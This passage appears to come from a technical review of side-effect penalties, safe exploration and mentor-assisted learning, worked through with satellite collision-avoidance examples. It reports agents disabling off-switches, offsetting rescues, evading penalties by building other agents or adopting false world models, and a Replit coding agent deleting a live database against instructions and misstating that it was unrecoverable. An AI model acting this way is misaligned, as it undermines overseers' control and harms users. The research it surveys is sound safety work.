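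This also separates a routine burn from a collision when the state includes the amount of propellant left. A satellite with enough propellant for 100 burns has 101 intact states, one for each amount left, plus the wreck. One burn makes one of these 102 states unreachable, for a penalty of about 0.01, while a collision at the start makes 101 unreachable, for a penalty of 0.99.

But the measure becomes less sensitive as damage accumulates. In Krakovna and colleagues' example with two vases, there are four states. Breaking one vase cuts off two of them, and breaking both cuts off three. With more vases, breaking k of them gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so the first adds 0.5 and the tenth adds only about 0.001. The penalty therefore gives an agent that has already broken ten vases almost no reason to spare the rest.

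Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. A designer who gets the reward wrong can correct it later, but the correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the new reward requires. Their method, attainable utility preservation, is a form of option value for goals that the designer has not yet written down. It uses a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and the penalty

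d = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the agent could earn under auxiliary reward i after taking action a. If two goals are each worth 10 when the agent waits, and an action lowers one to 6 and raises the other to 12, the penalty is (4 + 2)/20 = 0.3.

Turner and colleagues penalize increases in an agent's ability to achieve goals, as well as decreases, because an agent about to be switched off could achieve almost any goal much better by disabling the switch. A measure that counted only decreases would not penalize that action.

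Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started instead from the idea that side effects matter because people may want something else done in the same place afterward. Their agent earns an extra reward for staying able to do it:

βD(s) Σᵢ F(i) E[γᴺ]

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal i, N is the number of steps the best policy would take to get there, and D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. If the only possible future task is to return to the start, this becomes a reward for reversibility.

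In this simple form, the agent also gains by preventing changes that people are making. The full version therefore replaces N with the larger of N and N′, the number of steps to the goal from the baseline state. With γ at 0.9, a goal two steps from the agent's current state but five from the baseline earns 0.9⁵ = 0.59 rather than 0.81, so the agent gains nothing by improving on the baseline. If nothing in the environment is random, the reward lost on each goal equals the corresponding term in relative reachability, and the two methods create the same incentives.

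### Three baselines

The choice of baseline can cause worse behavior than the choice of measure. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to resist changes made by others. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor-belt restaurant, where a dish of sushi moves along the belt until a customer eats it. An agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt, because once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the dish exists.

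An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in both cases. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall and break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase is whole. After collecting the reward, it puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

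Turner and colleagues' stepwise inaction baseline compares the latest action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized for rescuing the vase only once, when it earns the reward, so it has no reason to undo the rescue. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, little has changed by the next step. When the vase lands, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent isn't penalized for the breakage.

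The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which compares two simulated futures, one where the agent takes the action and one where it does nothing, with the agent idle afterward in both. This handles the falling vase but not every delayed effect. In one of the 2020 paper's examples, an agent has to open a door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. The agent then leaves the door open, because closing it would save the vase but not remove the penalty.

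Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to the inaction baseline and suggested rewarding the agent for every moment the task stays done, so that it has no reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans replied that many tasks have no clear end, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off. They would let the agent undo effects that were only a means to completing the task, such as an open door, but not effects that were its purpose, such as an intact vase. Telling the two apart requires a causal model of the task.

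### From gridworlds to SafeLife

The first experiments used gridworlds, in which an agent moves between a few squares. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes with each combination of three baselines and three measures, which were unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Unreachability failed with every baseline because both ways of moving the box are irreversible, so the agent took the shorter path and wedged the box in a corner. Agents trained with the other two measures avoided this. With the stepwise baseline, they also left the sushi alone and kept the vase off the conveyor belt.

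Each agent used the penalty weight that did best on a hidden score of what the designer really wanted. A real designer has no such score, so the results show what the measures can do when tuned well.

Turner and colleagues compared variants of their method in five gridworlds. An agent using attainable utility preservation and a perfect model of the world passed all five tests. An agent using relative reachability failed two, disabling an off-switch in one and putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt in the other. This is weak evidence about which measure is better, because the version of relative reachability they tested used the inaction baseline and counted only decreases in reachability. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted increases as well as decreases.

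The agent without a world model also disabled the off-switch. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever was worth 250. Doing nothing for one step was worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty was the difference between these values, so it was 1 (before scaling) instead of nearly 250.

The 2020 experiments added puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes to places it can't retrieve them from. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode, counting interference in the sushi test and side effects in the others.

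| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward failed whenever the task itself required an irreversible action, such as collecting a coin. The exact future-tasks method worked but ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, where the neural-network approximation still allowed about a third of the damage.

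*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test based on the Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on their neighbors. Its worlds have billions of possible states, and small disturbances can spread. The first agents tested there did their tasks well but caused large side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. To create it, they let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the grid into one number, which served as the reward. The table compares the resulting agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

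| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray cells, few obstacles | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build gray cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Build gray cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A single reward unrelated to the task reduced the damage by a surprising amount. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying things makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can help detect damage. The size of the effect is less certain, because side effects in a later set of runs on the easiest task were just over half of the no-penalty level, compared with 28% in the earlier runs. Most of the agents were also tested only in the worlds where they had trained.

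Penalizing the agent for every cell that differed from the starting state is simpler than attainable utility preservation, and it prevented more damage in two of the tasks where nothing but the agent moved. In the task where cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered around and usually earned no reward.

SafeLife scores side effects by comparing the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have developed without the agent. This is an inaction baseline, so an agent could get a perfect score while allowing a disaster it could easily have prevented.

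### A satellite that will be hit unless it moves

None of these papers applies its measure to a satellite, but the calculation is short with the three-state model (on station, off station or wrecked). Suppose a fragment will certainly hit the satellite unless it fires its thrusters today, and afterward it faces only the usual small risk on each day it waits on station. Without discounting, the satellite can reach all three states from either intact state, since it will eventually be hit if it stays on station long enough. Once wrecked, it can only remain wrecked.

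| Baseline | Baseline state | Penalty for the collision | Penalty for the dodge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | On station | 2/3 | 0 |
| Inaction, decreases only | Wrecked | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction, absolute change | Wrecked | 0 | 2/3 |

The stepwise baseline gives the same values as the inaction baseline here, because doing nothing at the decisive step also ends in a wreck. Neither baseline penalizes the satellite for letting the collision happen. If the measure counts absolute change, it even penalizes the satellite for dodging, because the satellite can then still reach two states that it would otherwise have lost.

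A satellite with years of work ahead might dodge even without the penalty, to protect its future reward. The penalty matters more for one about to retire. Suppose it earns 1 for finishing its last day's work before the fragment hits, and 0 for breaking off to dodge. With the starting-state baseline, finishing the work is worth 1 − 2β/3, so the satellite dodges if the weight β is above 1.5. With an inaction baseline, no weight will make it dodge.

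With the ordinary inaction baseline and absolute change, a satellite that dodged would incur a penalty of 2β/3 on every later day, because in the baseline it is still wrecked. If the weight β is above 1.5, this penalty exceeds the daily reward of 1, and the satellite would do better to return to its station and wait for another fragment to hit it. This is offsetting, as when the agent puts the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline penalizes the dodge only once, so a satellite with five years left would still dodge at any weight below about 2,700.

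Even a penalty that counts only decreases in reachability can penalize the dodge. If no later fragment could hit the satellite, dodging would make the wrecked state permanently unreachable, and relative reachability with an inaction baseline would give a penalty of 1/3 for that loss. A designer can fix this by giving the wrecked state zero weight in the sum.

The collision carries no penalty because, as Krakovna and colleagues say in their 2020 paper, the baseline represents what happens by default, which need not be safe, and bad outcomes the agent doesn't cause are not side effects. That is reasonable for a cleaning robot in someone else's kitchen, but a satellite's operator is responsible for avoiding collisions, wherever the fragment came from. Lindner and colleagues raise the same problem with cars, since a driver who does nothing on a highway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues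 add that an agent driving on a winding road would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway.

The starting-state baseline penalizes the collision but brings back the sushi problem. A servicing craft with that baseline would have a reason to stop another operator from bringing down a dead rocket stage, since the stage was there at the start. A better baseline might be a policy experts already consider safe, such as making the standard avoidance burn. The baseline state would then be off station, with a penalty of 2/3 for the collision and 0 for the dodge. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Vanessa Kosoy that uses the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human as the reference.

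Both options assume that someone already knows how to avoid the collision. In that case, the designer can penalize the collision in the task reward or limit its probability, and reserve the impact penalty for damage that nobody anticipated.

### Penalties for language-model agents

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes recent work that applies these ideas to language models that use software tools. Most of this work grades individual actions instead of computing reachability. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation would take too many resources. *POLAR* (2026) gives an action the full score if an exact inverse exists, a lower score if compensation would leave some loss, and zero if the action permanently uses something up or has effects outside the system.

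Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, instead penalized specific bad actions during training while still rewarding success. On a benchmark of real command-line tasks, the penalty reduced harmful actions, such as deleting whole directories, from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The small model completed only about one task in ten with or without the penalty, so this test can't show whether the penalty would hinder a more capable agent.

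In a separate test, Li and Shi trained with the penalty alone, and success fell to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. They recommend penalizing an agent only for its actions, never for failing to act. That suits an agent making phone calls or editing files, but for the satellite about to be hit, doing nothing is the harmful choice. To follow their rule there, a designer would have to make survival part of the task reward.

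Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation by replacing the auxiliary rewards with scores from several smaller language models. The weight λ changes after each step:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

where ℓₜ is the harm just observed, α is the rate of harm that the designer will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. They tested it on a text adventure in which some choices are unethical, with ten runs of 100 steps for each setting.

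| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest choice | 0% | 35.0 |

This saves the designer from guessing the weight, but the weight rises only after something has gone wrong. That is too late when a single collision can scatter debris for centuries. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and their guarantee assumes that the baseline action does no harm.

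### Objections and replies

The penalty depends on how the designer describes the states. In the three-state model, a collision cuts off two of the three states, so the penalty is 0.67. If the model instead distinguishes 100 equally likely arrangements of the wreckage, it has 102 states, and the penalty for the same collision falls to about 0.03. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state by how much people care about reaching it, which would solve the problem if someone could supply the weights.

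Even experts can disagree about whether an action is reversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 software tools into five classes by how far their effects can be undone. When one of them reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels, and most of the others were stricter. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and who might already have seen the change. They also found that restoring a file to its earlier state can erase a colleague's later work. The same problem arises when a penalty measures change from the starting state, because the agent can reduce the penalty by undoing what other people have done.

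A description that is too detailed causes another problem, because almost every action changes something. A small burn, for example, alters the timing of all the satellite's later conjunctions. If the penalty counts every such change, the agent will do nothing. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, so that unpredictable changes largely cancel out, but in 2021 they knew of no working version of this method.

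Choosing the penalty's weight is no easier. In the SafeLife tests, a final weight of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. In the gridworlds, an agent with a weight above 1 never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode, after which it could not pursue any auxiliary goal. The obvious method is to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in *Low-impact agency* that the agent may go abruptly from useless to harmful, and that people may not notice if the harm comes much later. Lowering the weight in simulation first would catch some of these cases, but only those the simulator includes.

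Lindner and colleagues point out that each penalty weight corresponds to some limit on total impact, in the same way that a limit on collision probability implies a penalty for a collision. A designer who finds a limit easier to state can start with one, but still has to decide how much impact is acceptable.

Exact relative reachability also takes too much computation for most real systems, because it requires calculating how reachable every state is from every other. Describing a satellite's position and velocity with just ten values for each of the six coordinates gives a million states and a trillion pairs. Attainable utility preservation avoids this problem because it requires learning only the value of each auxiliary goal, and in SafeLife one goal was enough. However, the designer can no longer be sure that the chosen goal will be sensitive to the damage that matters.

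An agent might also do harm through others. Naiff and Goel discuss Stuart Armstrong's argument that an agent penalized for gaining abilities can avoid the penalty by building a second agent that has them. It could also persuade a person to act for it. In a simpler case, a satellite program penalized only for its own lost propellant can publish a path that forces a neighbor to dodge. One response is to measure the state of the world directly. Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed tracking billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and penalizing any changes, no matter who causes them. For satellites, the list could include every operator's propellant and the number of fragments at each altitude.

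Each of these penalties is only as reliable as the agent's model of the world. DART's navigation data showed it well clear of its target when they collided, so a penalty for contact calculated from those data would have been close to zero. Naiff and Goel add that an agent might benefit from adopting a false model in which its actions seem harmless.

Perhaps the deepest objection is that large changes are not always bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine a program that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't fix this, because the penalty depends on mass rather than harm. The designer could instead penalize only harmful effects, as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*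 (2025) does with a stepwise baseline. But the designer must then specify which effects are harmful, which the general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

Naiff and Goel think it may be easier to specify which changes are big than to specify everything people value. People who disagree about whether an action is good can often agree that it is a big change, and the agent could treat an action as high-impact if anyone considers it so. This would make the agent cautious, but it wouldn't help it choose which big changes to make. If the agent's states record only which objects are in orbit, a servicing craft receives the same penalty for bringing down a dead rocket stage as for bringing down a working satellite.

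## Learning when some errors cannot be recovered from

A penalty for irreversible change only helps if the agent can identify which actions are irreversible. Reinforcement learning agents normally learn what an action does by trying it, which is unsafe when the action could cause a collision.

### Why trial and error fails

Suppose a learner has two buttons and can press only one of them, once. One button gives a reward of 1 in every later round and the other gives 0, but the learner can't tell which is which. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. If it presses the left button with probability p, its expected regret over T rounds is (1 − p)T if left is the good button and pT if right is. These add up to T, so for any p, the expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one of the two cases.

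If the learner could switch buttons, it would try one for a round, switch if the reward was 0, and lose at most 1. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the version where the choice is permanent the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In that version, asking one question of a mentor who knows which button is good reduces the regret to zero.

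Some researchers avoid the problem by using a weaker standard of success called asymptotic optimality, which an agent meets if it eventually does as well as any policy could from its current position. A learner that has pressed the wrong button meets this standard immediately, because every policy earns 0 from then on.

Yet even this weak standard is dangerous if an agent has to meet it in every environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or be incapacitated, by which they mean that it reaches a point where it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself.

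The proof starts with a sequence of actions that the agent has tried n times. One possible world looks the same as the real one until the next try, after which every reward is the maximum. The agent cannot rule out that world from what it has seen, so if it must be optimal in every world, it has to try again. It therefore keeps repeating every sequence for as long as the opportunity recurs. If one sequence has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent on each try, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The theorem assumes that the real world does not offer near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent that had found such rewards could stop exploring.

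The result is less alarming for satellites than it sounds. A satellite in an orbit that nothing else crosses would count as incapacitated, even though it could work normally for years. A satellite also doesn't need to be optimal in every world a computer could simulate. An agent that weighs possible worlds by how plausible they are can decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always earns 0.5, while a second earns 0 until an unknown date and 1 afterward. The agent assigns a 50% chance to that date never coming. Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying. It may miss a large reward later, but it also stops taking risks to look for one.

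### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let an agent explore only if it can probably get home again. Suppose the agent leaves its home state and someone recalls it at a random time. Its exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy πᵣ for which

E[Pr(the agent reaches home from S using πᵣ)] ≥ δ

where S is the state at the moment of recall. The average covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. The agent must choose one return policy without knowing which map is correct. If the way home is on the left on one possible map and on the right on another, the agent isn't safe, even though both maps have a way home.

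Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. They replace the possible maps with their average and subtract a penalty for each uncertain step.

The penalty corrects an error that averaging would cause. Suppose a rover estimates an 80% chance that it can climb a certain slope. If the slope is too steep, every attempt will fail. But the average map treats each attempt as a new draw with an 80% chance of success, so it predicts that a rover that keeps trying will eventually succeed. For a step with success probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt. The map predicts an average of 1/p attempts, so the total penalty is 2(1 − p), or 40% here. The method is cautious because this is twice the true risk.

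At each step, the algorithm first finds the best return policy and then the exploration policy from which the agent should learn the most while meeting the safety condition. The agent takes one action, updates its map and repeats the calculation.

Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on real terrain data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. The table shows how much it learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured by the drop in the map's entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

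| Required chance of return | Fall in entropy | Average planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |

The rover with no requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average map without the penalty did just as badly, even with a required chance of 98%. With a requirement of 100%, safe exploration was impossible.

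Even a 98% chance of return would be far too low for a satellite. An operator who maneuvers when the collision probability reaches 1 in 10,000 would presumably want at least 99.99%, and the agent might then learn very little. The guarantee also holds only if the agent's beliefs about the environment are reasonable. It doesn't rule out harm along the way, since a chaser could knock a piece off its target and still fly back to its hold point.

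*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents a method that requires less computation. The agent begins with a few states and actions that it knows are safe, then works out which nearby ones are also safe. The method works only if danger changes gradually from one state to the next.

### Learning to reset

An agent without a map can try to learn how to return to its starting state. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together, one to do the task and one to restore that state. Before each action, the reset policy estimates how well it could recover afterward, in the simplest case as the probability of a successful reset. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent drops the action and the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, a person has to restore the starting state,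 which the paper calls a hard reset.

In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without lengthening training. In a simulation where a robot arm pushed a puck, the agent needed half as many hard resets as one that was reset after every attempt, and it eventually earned as much reward. In another simulation, where a running robot could fall off a cliff, the agent needed about a tenth as many hard resets and earned more reward.

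Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a hard reset. This is the method's main weakness. A few such accidents are tolerable with a robot in a laboratory, but not with satellites, because nobody can reset them after a collision.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) tested this weakness directly in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, using simulated tasks with a setting that makes mistakes harder to undo while keeping the goal within reach. One task contains a sink that pulls the agent in more strongly than the agent can push back. At the hardest setting, Leave no Trace and two other methods without hard resets became trapped in nearly every trial. None were trapped when the sink was the same size but had a weaker pull, so the cause was irreversibility rather than the obstacle itself.

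In a more realistic test, a robot arm moved objects near the edge of a table. As the safe margin shrank, the share of trials in which the arm pushed the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. An arm that was reset after every episode learned to avoid this completely. Shaik and Venkataraman also tried a safety shield that predicts which states are unrecoverable. Its predictions were accurate, but they mostly helped only when the agent could still avoid those states.

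### Learning from the order of events

Another approach looks for irreversible changes in recordings of past behavior. Films of a vase breaking are common, while films of the pieces joining up again are not. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a neural network to give each state a number h that tends to rise as time passes. The training maximizes

E[h(s′) − h(s)] − λE[(h(s′) − h(s))²]

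where s′ is the state that follows s, and λ limits how fast h can change. Consider two states in isolation, and suppose that a share p of the moves between them go from the first to the second. The best difference in h is then (2p − 1)/(2λ). This is zero if moves are equally common in both directions and largest if they all go one way. The agent's reward for each step is then reduced by β times any increase in h.

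Rahaman and colleagues trained the network on 4,096 recordings of an agent moving at random through a small grid full of vases. h stayed level while the agent moved around but rose by about the same amount each time the agent broke a vase, so the network had in effect learned to count broken vases. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, h rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall. An agent penalized for increases in h broke fewer vases but also reached its goal less often, perhaps because some goals were unreachable without breaking a vase.

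The method can mistake any steady trend for damage. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the state, h rose with the clock. A satellite's fuel gauge would probably have the same effect. The method also fails if the recordings come from someone who repairs broken pottery, because h may then rise when a vase is mended. Recording random actions instead avoids that problem, but no operator would fire a satellite's thrusters at random near other spacecraft. In a system without friction, such as an ideal pendulum, h contains no useful information.

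Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, train a program to put pairs of events from the same recording in order. If one event always comes after the other, an irreversible step probably separates them. *Learning to Undo* (2025) describes how to use this to score each action by the share of recorded pairs in which the resulting state comes after the current one. A score near 0.5 suggests that the action is reversible, and a score near 1 that it is irreversible. For example, if a satellite often moves on and off station, each state comes second in about half the pairs, whereas a wrecked satellite always comes after an intact one.

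Order is only indirect evidence, however. If an operator always retires satellites after moving them off station, that move will get a score of 1 even though the satellites could return. Shaik and Venkataraman add that the method can't recognize a trap once the system is in it, because an object lying out of reach on the floor looks the same whether the recording runs forward or backward. This limitation matters less for prevention, since the program could still learn to recognize the fall itself.

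For satellites, a bigger problem is that the recordings may not include any collisions. If one pass in 10,000 ended in a collision, designers would need about 30,000 recorded passes for a 95% chance of having even one collision in the data. They could add simulated collisions, but the estimate would then depend on the simulator.

### Learning from a mentor

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) presents PAINT, a method that trains a program to recognize irreversible states and calls a person when the agent appears to be in one. People don't have to watch an agent that is doing fine, but the method helps only if they can rescue the agent afterward. If they can't, the agent has to ask before it acts.

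Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that never explores by itself. It either takes the action it currently rates highest or lets a mentor choose. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the chance that it hands over control falls to zero. In the long run, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor.

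Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10 by 10 grid where a fifth of the squares contained traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor choose in about 6.7% of steps. They caution that only Mentee's exploration is safe. It could still walk into a trap if it wrongly rated an action as good.

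Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, published in 2019, has a stricter rule. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. According to Plaut and colleagues, the agent's long-run reward approaches the best possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of choosing the best one. The mentor can therefore be much less skilled than the agent eventually becomes.

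However, Kosoy's guarantee covers only a finite number of states, and the limit on regret grows in proportion to that number. Even a coarse description of a satellite's position and velocity has about a million states. The agent would have to learn about each one separately, even if two differed by only a few metres.

### A guarantee for unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues remove this restriction by letting the agent apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. In their main theorem, they prove that the agent's regret, measured against the mentor, and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of time steps. Over a long enough run, the average regret per step and the share of steps with a question therefore fall toward zero. This holds even though the agent never sees its rewards and nobody resets it.

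The theorem requires the mentor's advice to carry over between similar states. If the agent is in state s and takes the action the mentor would recommend in state s′, instead of the one the mentor would recommend in s, the probability of avoiding catastrophe can change by at most L times the distance between the two states. The agent must also be able to observe the whole state and measure distances between states perfectly. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies simple enough to learn from examples. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor.

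At each step, the agent predicts what the mentor would do. It then looks for the most similar earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If that state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks for help and does what the mentor recommends. Otherwise it follows its prediction. It also asks roughly k questions at random times to improve its predictions.

The proof adds up the damage from wrong predictions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about T/k mistakes in T steps. Each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe, because the mentor took the same action in a state no more than ε away. If the state has n dimensions and a = 1/(2n + 2), Plaut and colleagues set k = T¹⁻ᵃ and ε = T⁻²ᵃ. The total added risk is then about

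(T/k) × ε = Tᵃ × T⁻²ᵃ = T⁻ᵃ

which falls to zero as T grows. A catastrophe can cost the agent at most T, so the regret is about T × T⁻ᵃ = T¹⁻ᵃ. Questions about unfamiliar states don't change the total much, since about (1/ε)ⁿ = T¹⁻²ᵃ regions of radius ε are enough to cover the whole space.

This proves that an agent can learn in a world with traps without falling into them much more often than its mentor would. But the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls very slowly when a state has many dimensions. The table gives this share, approximately T⁻ᵃ, over a million decisions.

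| Dimensions of the state | Share of decisions with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 6 (position and velocity of one object) | 37% |
| 12 (position and velocity of two objects) | 59% |

With six dimensions, the share would not fall to 1% until after 10²⁸ decisions. These figures leave out constants that could make them much larger or smaller, and Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that giving the agent examples before it starts would considerably reduce the number of questions.

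### A mentor for satellites

Starlink's fleet makes about 1,138 avoidance maneuvers a day. An agent that asked a person about 37% of them would ask some 420 questions a day. At ten minutes each, people would spend 70 hours a day answering them. The operator could reduce this workload by training the agent on past decisions and describing each conjunction with fewer numbers, such as the estimated miss distance, its error and the time left.

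Omitting a number the agent needs from the state would undermine the guarantee, though. Without the forecast error, for example, the agent couldn't tell a conjunction that calls for a burn from one that calls for more tracking. If the other satellite can maneuver, the state must also include its plans.

Faulty sensors can make a dangerous state look familiar. An agent that relied on DART's navigation data might not have asked for help, so the check for unfamiliar states needs a separate source of data.

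The theorem also assumes that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. Moldovan and Abbeel give a communication delay of 16.6 minutes for a Mars rover, which could drive about 20 m before new instructions arrived. A rover can usually stop and wait, but a chaser closing at 5 cm/s would travel about 50 m in that time. The chaser should ask at a hold point or on a passively safe path, where it can wait for an answer. In a conjunction, a satellite can ask about the state it expects to be in several hours later. The mentor can also approve a backup burn in case the forecast changes while the satellite is out of contact.

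Some tasks may have no competent mentor. No robot had captured an uncontrolled satellite by September 2026, so nobody could teach an agent from experience how to do it. Engineers could practice in a simulator, but their advice would then reflect the simulator's errors. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions without recognizing the danger, only because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. An agent that copies the mentor would avoid them too, but a person who only approves or rejects the agent's proposals might let one through.

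### Language-model agents

Software agents based on language models can usually get help more easily, because a person is often available and most of the agents' work can wait. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful with destructive actions, because stopping for confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before one. Waiting can seriously delay long tasks, so Anthropic also wants Claude to look for ways to keep working in the meantime, such as making choices that people can easily reverse.

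In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic classified 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its API as irreversible, and found that on complex tasks its coding agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. But an agent that asks often can still fail to ask before a damaging action. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database after he had told it not to make any changes. The agent also misjudged whether the deletion was reversible, wrongly telling him that the data could not be restored.

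## Testing and limiting a controller whose failures cannot be rehearsed

An agent that asks for help still makes some decisions alone, so someone has to judge whether it makes them safely enough. Engineers can test most software by running it until it fails, fixing the fault and running it again, but they can't do this when a single failure could leave debris that lasts for centuries.

### What a clean record can show

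If a controller fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. After n clean trials, an assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

In its filing on Starlink's 207,152 avoidance maneuvers in six months, SpaceX mentions no collision but doesn't explicitly state that there was none. If there was none, the upper bound on the collision rate is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per maneuver. To show that the rate is below Starlink's maneuver threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁷, SpaceX would need ten million maneuvers without a collision, or about 24 years' worth at the current pace. If one maneuver ended in a collision, it would need about 16 million maneuvers in total.

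Commercial aviation faces the same problem. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that the industry requires protection against any failure expected more than once per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion flight hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously.

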